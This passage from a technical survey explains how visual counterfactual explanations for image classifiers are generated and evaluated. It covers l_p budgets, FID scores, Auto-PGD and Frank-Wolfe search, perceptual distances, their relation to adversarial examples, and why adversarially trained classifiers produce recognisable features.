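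In the four-pixel example, if no pixel may change by more than 0.35, the smallest l_1 change is (0.35, 0.1, 0, −0.35), which is almost exactly the l_1.5 solution. A capped l_1 budget might therefore give similar counterfactuals, and its two limits, one on the total change and one on each pixel, are easier to explain than an exponent of 1.5. But Shirian and colleagues tested attacks rather than explanations, and adversarially trained classifiers varied more in how they responded to the cap. A method can also forbid changes outside a chosen part of the image, as in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024).

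### A realism score that rewards doing nothing

To compare thousands of images, Boreiko and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, the realism score that also served in the test of early stopping. It relies on a neural network called Inception, which converts each image into a list of features. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

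FID = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_rΣ_a)^(1/2))

The lists μ_r and μ_a contain the average value of each feature for the real and altered images. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_a describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower FID is better, and it is 0 when the two groups have the same averages and covariances.

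A method that returns every photograph unchanged gets a perfect score when the comparison group contains those same photographs, and barely altered images score almost as well. For example, l_1.5 counterfactuals of test photographs scored 9.4 for an ordinarily trained network, close to the 8.4 for an adversarially trained one. Yet the changes that gave the ordinary network high confidence added no recognisable features of the target class.

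Boreiko and colleagues dealt with this by adding images from ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, two collections of photographs that fall outside the classifier's usual range and that ImageNet classifiers handle badly. Leaving these images unchanged earns a poor score because they do not resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs. On this part of the test, the ordinary network scored 50.3 and the adversarially trained one 24.3, a much larger gap than on the first part.

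The paper averages the two scores. For the classifier in most of its examples, which had extra training against several distances, the results were:

| Distance and budget | Test photographs | Out-of-distribution images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1, 400 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| l_1.5, 50 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| l_2, 12 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |

In these figures, l_1 is clearly worse, but l_1.5 is only slightly better than l_2, and that advantage depends on the classifier. Before the extra training, the same network averaged 16.4 with l_1.5 and 15.6 with l_2. On CIFAR10's small images, l_1.5 had the best average for six of seven classifiers. The exception was the robust classifier of Augustin and colleagues, which averaged 19.5 with l_1.5 and 19.1 with l_2.

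Jeanneret and colleagues proposed a different correction, called split FID. They divide the photographs into two halves, alter one, compare it with the unaltered half, and average the results of ten repetitions. In one test on faces, their l_2 version had a better ordinary FID than an older method (16.4 against 18.7, where lower is better) but a worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8). *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports both scores.

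Splitting the photographs prevents an image from being compared with its own original, but a method can still do well by changing nothing, because an untouched photograph from one half looks as real as those in the other. Using out-of-distribution images addresses that problem more directly, although the method then has the unusual task of turning a strange picture into a convincing example of a class it may not contain.

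### What viewers preferred

The 18 machine learning researchers who rated Boreiko and colleagues' images saw the l_1, l_1.5 and l_2 versions of 94 target images. For each quality, they could choose any number of the three versions, or none. The percentages show how often they chose each:

| Quality | l_1 | l_1.5 | l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
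| Subtle but understandable changes | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

On meaningful features, l_1.5 and l_2 were practically tied (p = 0.6, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large). The lead of l_1.5 was more convincing for realism (p = 0.02) and especially for subtlety (p = 0.00005). These p-values are rough because the test assumes the two sets of answers are independent, but the same people judged the same photographs under each distance.

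The viewers found features of the target class about equally often with either distance, and this result matters most to someone who wants to know which features a classifier has learned. The case for l_1.5 is therefore that it adds less clutter around those features. Even so, the viewers called fewer than two in five of its images realistic. All the viewers worked in machine learning, and a doctor or a photographer might have judged the images differently.

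### Searching with projections

For a neural network, no formula gives the best image within the budget, so the search proceeds in steps. Projected gradient ascent starts from the original image or a random image within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the logarithm of the target confidence and moves the image in the direction that increases the logarithm fastest. If the result exceeds the budget or has pixel values outside 0 to 1, the method projects it, replacing it with the nearest image that satisfies both limits.

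With the four-pixel classifier and an l_2 budget of 0.6, a first step of length 1.2 leads to (1.3, 0.9, 0.5, −0.3). This image exceeds the budget, and two of its values are outside the allowed pixel range. The nearest allowed image, (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1), is the best one within the budget. One step is enough here because the gradient is the same everywhere. With a neural network, the search needs many steps. Long steps can skip past a good image, while short ones may not reach it in the time available.

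*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which chooses the step length automatically. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the same method when the aim is to minimise. The first step is twice the budget, as in the example above. Later steps add momentum by combining 75% of the newly computed move with 25% of the previous one, then projecting again.

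At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step length if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the result, or if the best result has not improved since then and the step length did not change at that last checkpoint. After halving, the search returns to the best image found so far. In a run of 75 steps, the first three checkpoints come after steps 17, 31 and 43, and the later ones follow at shorter intervals. The search thus explores widely at first and then refines a promising image.

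Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of the ordinary method, using three fixed step lengths with and without momentum, on 43 classifiers trained to resist small changes under l_∞. Their goal was to cause mistakes, which requires a very similar search. When all used the logarithm of the confidence, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was modest, with the classifiers still correct on 54.0% of images after Auto-PGD and 54.8% after the ordinary version that was most often the strongest.

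The paper also found that such searches can stall, because the gradient of the logarithm of a confidence p shrinks as p approaches 1. In the four-pixel example, the gradient is 1 − p times the weights. If p is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to 0 and the search has no direction to follow. This happened with one CIFAR10 classifier, and dividing its scores by a constant before the search solved the problem. A search for a visual counterfactual that strengthens an already confident decision can stall in the same way.

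Projection is easy for l_2 and l_∞ but requires more care for l_1, as Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box*. Earlier methods projected onto the l_1 budget and then clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, which wastes part of the budget. The same problem arises when choosing a direction. In the four-pixel example with an l_1 budget of 0.75, the best move without pixel limits puts the whole change into one of the strongest pixels, say the first. That pixel can rise by only 0.5, so clipping it leaves a score of −0.5 and the decision does not flip.

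A search that accounts for the limits raises the first pixel by 0.5 and uses the remaining 0.25 on the fourth, which brings the score to 0. In general, the best l_1 move pushes the pixel value with the strongest effect on the score to the end of its range, then the next strongest, and so on until the budget runs out. This also helps explain the coloured dots, because red, green and blue are separate values, and pushing one to its limit can turn a grey pixel bright red.

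### Searching without projections

No efficient projection was available for l_1.5, so Boreiko and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and doesn't need one. Each step approximates the logarithm of the confidence as a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the current gradient as the weights. The method finds the allowed image that maximizes this sum, then moves part of the way toward it. This partial move stays within the budget and the pixel limits because they define a convex set, meaning that every image on the straight line between two allowed images is also allowed.

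Finding the best image for the weighted sum is a small problem of its own. If w is the gradient at the current image, x the original photograph and δ the change to it, the problem is

maximise w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021), in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, gave the solution without the pixel limits and used it, together with robust classifiers, to make sparse counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues added the limits. For any p above 1, each pixel value should move in the direction of its gradient's sign, by

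|δ_i| = min{ r_i, (|w_i| / (pμ))^(1/(p − 1)) }

Here r_i is the room that the value has left, which is 1 − x_i if it should rise and x_i if it should fall. The number μ weights a penalty on the size of the change. Without pixel limits, the best change is the one at which the gain and the penalty grow at the same rate. Per unit of movement, the gain grows by |w_i| and the penalty by pμ|δ_i|^(p − 1), and setting these equal gives the second term in the formula. If the result is larger than r_i, the value stops at the end of its range.

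A smaller penalty μ leads to larger changes, so exactly one value of μ uses up the budget, and sorting the pixel values is a quick way to find it. If the budget is so large that every pixel value with a nonzero gradient can reach the end of its range, no penalty is needed.

For the four-pixel classifier, including the limits in the formula gives a higher confidence than applying them afterward. With an l_1.5 budget of 0.9, the formula without limits gives a change of (0.54, 0.14, 0, −0.54). Cutting the first and fourth changes to 0.5 and −0.5 leaves part of the budget unused and gives a confidence of 0.65. The formula with limits uses that part on the second pixel, for a change of (0.5, 0.28, 0, −0.5) and a confidence of 0.69. In tests on neural networks, including the limits also gave a small but consistent improvement.

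Once the method has found this best image, s, it mixes it with the current image:

new image = (1 − γ) × current image + γ × s

The share γ plays the role of the step length. Earlier versions kept it fixed or reduced it on a schedule that somebody had to tune. The new version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, sets it to M / (2 + √k) at step k, where M starts at 2. At the checkpoints, it multiplies M by 0.75 under the same two conditions that make Auto-PGD halve its step. The first move goes all the way to s. By step 25, γ has fallen to 0.29 if M is still 2. (The paper's appendix gives a slightly different formula, M / √(k + 2), which would exceed 1 on the first step.)

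Boreiko and colleagues compared Auto-Frank-Wolfe with nine fixed values of γ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and with various decreasing schedules. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached the highest average log-confidence in runs of 75 steps, the length they used for all their counterfactuals, and came second with 25 or 125 steps. In a further test on CIFAR10 with l_2, a tuned schedule did best, but its setting had to be chosen again for each classifier and distance. The main advantage of Auto-Frank-Wolfe is that it needs no tuning.

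Comparing l_1.5 with l_2 would be unfair if one of the search methods were much weaker. Both methods can be used with l_2, so the paper compared them there on 10,000 images. They reached similar confidences, with Auto-PGD slightly higher. The search method is therefore unlikely to explain the better ratings for l_1.5.

### Local optima and several answers

Both methods follow gradients, so both can stop before reaching the best image within the budget. Suppose brightening a photograph's background can raise the target confidence from 0.10 to at most 0.40, while reshaping the animal's ears would first lower it to 0.05 and then raise it to 0.80. A search that starts at the photograph and follows the gradient will brighten the background and stop at 0.40, which is called a local optimum.

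Tsiligkaridis and Roberts describe how the Frank-Wolfe gap shows when the Frank-Wolfe method can make no further progress. The gap is the largest improvement that the weighted-sum approximation predicts anywhere within the budget. If it is 0, the search has reached a stationary point, where the gradient gives no direction of improvement within the budget. The smallest gap found so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t steps, so making it ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many steps. This guarantees only that the search approaches a stationary point, which could be the image with the brightened background and a confidence of 0.40.

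The usual remedy is to repeat the search from different starting points. Boreiko and colleagues ran each search from five random points and kept the image with the highest confidence. This makes a poor result less likely, but five points cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. When a counterfactual doesn't show a feature, the classifier may ignore that feature or the search may have missed it.

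Keeping only the best run also discards alternatives. Two runs might reach confidences of 0.95 and 0.94, one by changing an animal's ears and the other by changing its fur. Even with a perfect search, there can be several equally good answers, such as the many ways to divide an l_1 change between two pixels of the four-pixel classifier.

Methods that use image generators can produce different counterfactuals for the same photograph by varying the random noise. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the average perceptual difference between pairs of these counterfactuals, which was 0.110 for their method and 0.213 for an older one. However, some of the older method's variety came from altering backgrounds, which reveals little about the classifier, so a more varied set is not always more informative.

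The highest-scoring image within the budget may also be the wrong one to show. Bender and colleagues warn that a search can exploit small local irregularities in a classifier that do not reflect its general behavior. A longer search with more restarts is better at finding the maximum, so it may also be better at finding these irregularities. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) checks for this by counting how many of the changed images also change the prediction of a retrained classifier.

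### What pixel distances miss

Pixel distances compare each value only with the value at the same position, so a small shift can count as a large change. If a photograph of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every value changes by 1. At 224 by 224 pixels, that is an l_2 distance of 388, more than 30 times the budget of 12, although a viewer would hardly notice. Adding a faint texture that changes every value by 0.03 produces a distance of only 11.6, which fits within the budget. Real photographs are smoother than stripes, but the same problem remains. A search with a pixel budget can easily repaint a dog's fur, but turning its head may be out of reach.

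A counterfactual may therefore show new colours and textures because they use little of the budget, even if the classifier responds just as strongly to shape or position. Every l_p distance has this problem, since all of them are computed from the same differences between single values.

Perceptual distances are meant to measure differences as people see them. A common one is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which feeds both images into a neural network and compares its internal activations. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used LPIPS to limit the size of a change in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They put the normalised activations from all layers into one long list, φ(x) for image x and φ(z) for image z, and required ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. In a study with online participants, this distance agreed well with how noticeable people found seven kinds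 of change.

A perceptual budget makes the search harder. Two images can each be within the budget while their average, a blurred double exposure, is outside it. The allowed set is therefore not convex, which removes the guarantee the Frank-Wolfe method relies on. Exact projection onto the set is also difficult, so Laidlaw and colleagues either approximated it or added a penalty for exceeding the budget and adjusted the penalty's weight during the search.

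LPIPS can also give a harmless change a larger distance than an adversarial one, which is made to mislead a model. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it gave an LPIPS distance of 0.074, while adversarial changes averaged 0.067. A budget of 0.07 would have allowed a typical adversarial change but excluded the crop.

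A perceptual distance is itself a neural network, so a search can fool it along with the classifier. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that changes too small to see can severely distort such distances. The paper builds new ones from robust versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. After further training on human judgements of which of two images looks more like a third, these were nearly as accurate as the best existing distances and much harder to fool.

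Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to visual counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. They measure distance by comparing the activations of a robust network, and minimise it along a whole path of generated images from the original to the target class. The path initially connects the original to a real example of the target class, which makes the search less likely to get stuck near the original.

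On photographs of animals, an older method that penalises pixel distance stayed closer to the originals in l_2 than the new method, at 0.73 compared with 1.14. When distance was measured with a separate robust network, the new method was closer, at 0.31 compared with 2.70. The older method's images had small pixel changes that fooled the classifier without showing the target class. The second measurement somewhat favours the new method, which had minimised a distance of the same kind. Zaher and colleagues also add a weighted classifier error to their objective instead of setting a fixed perceptual budget, so they again face the difficulties of choosing a weight.

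A perceptual distance is also objectionable in principle, because it uses one network that nobody fully understands to explain another. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports LPIPS among its measurements but leaves it out of the method, which is meant to be transparent. If a feature is missing under a perceptual budget, the cause might be the classifier, the search or the network that measures the distance. A pixel budget doesn't need that last network, since anybody can check by subtraction how much of an image has changed.

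A distance could also depend on the task. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses training images to judge whether a change is likely to alter what an image shows, so two changes of equal pixel size can be assigned different distances. This measure was designed for testing robustness, where changes that turn one object into another should not be allowed. A visual counterfactual needs those changes, so a budget based on this distance would have to assign them small distances and assign larger ones to all other changes.

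## Is a visual counterfactual just an adversarial example?

Search methods for visual counterfactuals, such as Auto-PGD, can also be used as adversarial attacks. With an ordinarily trained classifier, they usually produce faint noise in which a person sees no sign of the target class. Researchers disagree about whether this noise is a failed explanation or a correct one that people cannot interpret.

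### The same search, with one condition added

Let x be an image whose correct class is y, and let f_k(z) be the classifier's score for class k on a changed image z. In slightly simplified notation, Augustin and colleagues call z an adversarial example if its pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and

‖x − z‖_p ≤ ε and f_k(z) > f_y(z) for some class k other than y

while an oracle, an ideal observer who knows the right answer, would still assign z to y without hesitation. The oracle condition implies that z shows no meaningful features of another class.

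Often an attacker wants one particular wrong class, t. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write this targeted attack as

minimise L(z, t) subject to ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual loss is −log p(z), so the attacker maximises p(z), the confidence in t. This is the budget formula for a visual counterfactual. If an attacker and a developer choose the same photograph, classifier, target, distance and budget, they look for the same image.

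In practice, adversarial attacks and visual counterfactuals use different budgets. Augustin and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR10 with an l_2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, that changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of its range. Attacks within this budget reduced the accuracy of their ordinarily trained classifier from 96.2% to 0.0%. For visual counterfactuals they used budgets of up to 3. They point out that, with a robust classifier, images changed this much are often no longer adversarial, because their true class has changed or become ambiguous.

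The search uses every part of the definition except the oracle, which gives an image's true class. For the four-pixel classifier, a budget of 0.6 gives the image (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1), which the classifier assigns to the target class. If an image truly belongs to that class when its average brightness is above 0.6, the classifier is wrong and the changed image is adversarial, because its average is 0.55. If the class instead consists of images whose first pixel is brighter than the fourth by at least 0.5, the classifier is right, even though the weights, the search and the result are the same.

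### Possible worlds and meaningful changes

DeepFool, a well-known adversarial attack, looks for the smallest change that alters an image's classification. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that attacks make poor explanations because attackers use distances that favour tiny changes to many variables, and because the changed images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They wrote that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the original image. They thought researchers would need better ways to characterise natural images before anyone could rely on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

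Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They answer the complaint about distances by citing attacks that change a single pixel, which was enough to move the classifier to at least one wrong class for most images. The change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. They answer the appeal to possible worlds by noting that some attacks still work after someone prints the image and photographs it with a cheap camera. People also often make manipulated images, so it is odd to call them impossible.

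The idea of a possible world can also be expressed statistically. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats a changed image as adversarial if it falls outside the data distribution, where a network's behaviour is highly unpredictable. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) say that an adversarial image is often valid and close to the original but not realistic. This approach avoids calling a printed photograph impossible, but it requires someone to decide which images are natural enough.

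Browne and Swift argue that the two differ in the meaning of what changes. An applicant understands a change in income, but a change in the redness of one pixel means nothing to anybody. They imagine a better explanation that refers to a unit inside the network: the image would have been classified as a "car" instead of a "building" if the unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. But many units have no such clear meaning, and researchers found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

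A change to meaningful inputs can still be an attack. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Timo Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Everyone understands what a pet is, but she has still tricked the bank. An explanation can also come from changing inputs that mean nothing individually. The pointed ears and antlers that appeared with robust classifiers came from a search that changed only pixel values. For such a change to be an explanation, a person has to be able to recognise what it depicts as a whole.

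### Does the true label settle it?

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing, because a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. If a classifier labelled every handwritten digit correctly, a search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, but the classifier would correctly label the new image a 9. Unlike a counterfactual, an adversarial example must therefore be misclassified.

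He also explains why searches on photographs mostly end in errors. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of image space, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image that a classifier assigns to another class is therefore likely to be unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and its predictions for such images are unreliable.

The true label does not separate useful changes from useless ones, though. Suppose an ordinary classifier mislabels a photograph of a dung beetle, and adding invisible noise corrects the prediction. The changed photograph is not adversarial, because the classifier now gets it right, but the noise is no more informative than the noise in an attack. Conversely, a picture that a classifier mistakes for an apple because of a watermark may well count as adversarial, yet it reveals the fault that a developer is looking for. Freiesleben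 accepts that such errors can make counterfactuals useful for finding bugs and contesting decisions. His criterion therefore helps more in deciding what to call a changed image than in choosing which one to use as an explanation.

His other, less important criterion is closeness. A counterfactual must be the nearest input that is classified differently, while an attacker only has to stay within some distance of the original. Without this requirement, a bank might show an applicant an alternative that also differs in gender, even though gender had no effect on the decision. Taken literally, the rule excludes most visual counterfactuals made with a fixed budget, because they go past the nearest point where the class changes. It also excludes all those that raise the score of the class the classifier already chose.

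Irrelevant changes are rarely a problem in an exact search with an l_2 budget, because they use up distance that could raise the confidence. They become possible when there is budget left after all the useful changes have been made, as happens for the four-pixel classifier with a budget of 1.0. The best image in the earlier table, (1, 1, 0.5, 0), is only 0.87 from the original. The image (1, 1, 1, 0) is also within budget and has the same confidence, 0.73, so a viewer shown this image could wrongly conclude that the third pixel matters.

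In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) identify adversarial examples by the size of the change instead of the true label. They treat an image on the way to a counterfactual as adversarial as long as no single input has changed by more than ε. Anyone can check this without an oracle to supply the true label. But the rule includes images that have not yet changed the classifier's decision, and it leaves out attacks that change one pixel drastically.

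### How closely the methods agree

Definitions do not show how similar the results of actual methods are. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter and colleagues' weighted sum with DeepFool. They assumed that the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, at least near the original, and penalised the squared l_2 distance. Let w be the list of weights, f(x) the current score, s the desired score and λ the weight on the distance. The two methods then make these changes:

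weighted sum: δ = w × (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²)

DeepFool: δ = w × (−f(x)) / ‖w‖²

Both changes are multiples of w, so they alter the same features in the same proportions and differ only in size. If the desired score is 0, where the decision flips, they converge as λ approaches 0.

For the four-pixel classifier, ‖w‖² is 9 and the score is −1.5. DeepFool's change has length 0.5, the same as the smallest flip. The weighted sum gives a length of 0.45 when λ is 1 and 0.495 when λ is 0.1, both just short of the flip. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the weighted sum matches DeepFool exactly when λ is ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. Here that λ is 1.125, and the score rises only to −0.17.

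They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two results, and none of the distances they measured exceeded it. This is weak evidence because the bound can be very loose. In the four-pixel example with λ = 1, the bound is 4, but the two results are 0.05 apart and no two four-pixel images can be more than 2 apart.

Their direct comparisons are more informative. They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on three tables of personal data, covering incomes, bail decisions and credit applications. For the networks, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on the bail data and 0.93 on the income data, where 1 means an identical order.

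Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test images, and they used an l_2 distance for both methods. Wachter and colleagues had recommended a form of l_1, and minimizing that distance can change the four-pixel classifier's decision without changing the second pixel. The agreement between the methods therefore depends partly on using the same distance for both.

### Noise as a true explanation

Suppose noise too faint to see moves an ordinary classifier from "dog" to "cat". The noise correctly describes the classifier's behavior, since adding it changes the answer. A method that rejects the noise and searches for a visible change, such as pointed ears, gives a more readable picture but may conceal how the classifier works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, from how convincing people find the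 explanation. It warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such noise carries real information. They applied a small targeted attack to each CIFAR10 training picture and relabelled the picture as the target class, so a dog with faint noise might be labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. With randomly chosen targets, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

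In a harder version, all pictures of a class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible features would call real dogs cats. The classifier trained on these pictures was still right on 43.7% of the test pictures, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that a small change to the image can reverse. To a classifier, ears are no more natural than any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. They argue that as long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful to it and meaningful to people.

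The experiment shows that a network can learn from the noise, but it does not measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on such patterns when it classifies an unaltered picture of a dog. Some adversarial noise also contains nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn to classify ordinary pictures well. People may also be able to interpret some adversarial noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people picked the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

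These results also weaken the check with a retrained classifier in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transfer between networks that have learned similar non-robust features. The check can therefore detect noise that works on only one classifier but would miss noise that works on many.

### What a person can use

The reply to the argument from faithfulness is that an explanation has to be usable. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual that a human can understand, so a counterfactual that differs from the original image only by unreadable noise is not an explanation. One such image gives a developer useful evidence that the classifier is fragile, but more of them add little.

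The warning by Bender and colleagues about local irregularities in a classifier raises another objection, that noise can be unfaithful too. This is convincing for noise that works on one classifier and one image, but much less so for noise from which a new classifier learned to recognise most ordinary test pictures.

People also have reason to distrust explanations they find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that persuasion may be a goal of the explanation's provider but not of its recipient. For example, a bank or a software company may prefer a tidy explanation to an accurate one.

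The two sides partly agree, because both would change the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that people cannot understand non-robust features, and they think readable explanations require building human assumptions into training. Augustin and colleagues want visible features and accept that an ordinarily trained classifier will not produce them. They choose not to impose these features with an image generator, because they want the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful. A robust classifier mostly ignores the noise, so a search faithful to the classifier can return visible changes.

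Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) also argue that the model, rather than the method that generates explanations, should be responsible for making them realistic. During training, they generate counterfactuals and train the classifier to tell them apart from real examples of the target class, until the counterfactuals resemble those examples. They also use the early, small changes for adversarial training. Across nine data sets, the average distance between the counterfactuals and real examples fell by 16%. The only images were handwritten digits, for which the distance fell by 6% and a second measure was inconclusive.

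Their tests mainly used a search method from *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), which keeps the result consistent with what the classifier has learned about the target class. The method is meant to produce realistic-looking counterfactuals only if the classifier has learned realistic features.

Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and restrict which image changes the search can make. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, move the attack from the pixels to a compressed representation of the image. Oueslati and colleagues use a diffusion model, partly because robust classifiers are often less accurate. These methods are meant to keep noise out of the image, even if the classifier would respond to it.

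Someone explaining an ordinary classifier could show the results of two searches. A search restricted to realistic images can reveal visible features that affect the decision, and an unrestricted search can show how little noise is enough to change it. A doctor who saw only the realistic image might think a diagnosis depended on a visible lesion, and not learn that an invisible change to the scan could also reverse it.

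## Why do adversarially trained classifiers produce recognisable features?

An ordinary classifier responds to noise too faint for people to see, so a search that maximises its confidence mostly returns noise. Adversarial training reduces this response by training the classifier on the worst small changes to its training images. Faint noise then raises the confidence very little, and the search has to make a bigger change. But a bigger change could be stronger noise, so robustness alone does not explain why the search draws pointed ears on a cat.

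### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe adversarial training as the same problem with a second search inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct class and δ for a change to the image. In this min-max problem, the inner search looks for the change within the budget that maximises the loss, and the outer search adjusts the weights to minimise the loss on the changed image.

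For a neural network, both searches are approximate. In their CIFAR10 experiments, Augustin and colleagues took seven steps of projected gradient ascent on each training picture before each weight update. An update therefore needs about eight gradient computations instead of one, which makes adversarial training slow.

In the four-pixel example, suppose the original image is a training image that the classifier already labels correctly. The target score is −1.5 and the loss is 0.20. The worst change of l_2 length 0.2 raises the target score by 0.6, which increases the loss to 0.34. Adversarial training minimises this worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the loss on the unchanged image. The rise of 0.6 is the length of the change, 0.2, times the length of the weight vector, 3, so one way to reduce the worst-case loss is to shrink the weights. Shrinking a weight reduces accuracy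 only if its pixel helps to tell the classes apart, so the weights of uninformative pixels can be shrunk with the least effect on accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which this effect is large. Each example has one strong feature, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features, which each barely favour the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.04 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature alone points to the correct class 52% of the time, but their average does so more than 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the average.

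An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves that average to the wrong side, so the classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so the same attack cannot change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a simple linear classifier that minimises the worst-case loss is 95% accurate with or without the attack, the same as using the strong feature alone.

A search for a counterfactual could move the ordinary classifier by shifting thousands of weak features by amounts that nobody would notice, but to move the robust one it would have to change the strong feature. The same reasoning explains pointed ears if the strong patterns in photographs are also the ones that people recognise, but an artificial task cannot establish that.

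### Classifiers that can draw

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the loss gradient as a picture, which shows the pixels that affect the loss most. The gradients of robust classifiers matched what people see in the image much more closely than those of ordinary classifiers. They argue that because people ignore small pixel changes, a classifier that learns to ignore them too will rely on features more like the ones people use.

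In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used such gradients to create images. To draw a given class, they started with a random image whose pixel values had the same averages and correlations as the training images of that class. They then searched within an l_2 budget for the image with the lowest loss for the class. This is the same search that produces a visual counterfactual, except for the starting point. They used similar searches to fill in missing parts of photographs, turn sketches into realistic pictures, and change apples into oranges.

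On ImageNet, the created images had a higher Inception score than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time (259 compared with 233), but a worse FID (36.0 compared with 7.4, where lower is better). The Inception score probably overstates how realistic the images were. It rises when the Inception network classifies images confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise the confidence of other networks too. The robust network that produced the images classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a classifier can be used to produce recognisable features of a class without being especially good at recognising that class.

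A search can only produce features that the classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained some classifiers only to tell horses from zebras. The search changed the animals' colours and stripes when it used an l_2-robust classifier, but failed to produce meaningful changes with an l_∞-robust one. They suggest that a classifier can solve such a simple task using cues like the background. Someone who wants to know how the classifier works would still learn something from a search that fails to produce a picture of a zebra.

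Robust gradients are also useful for generating images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produced better images when guided by a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one.

### Low confidence around unrelated pictures

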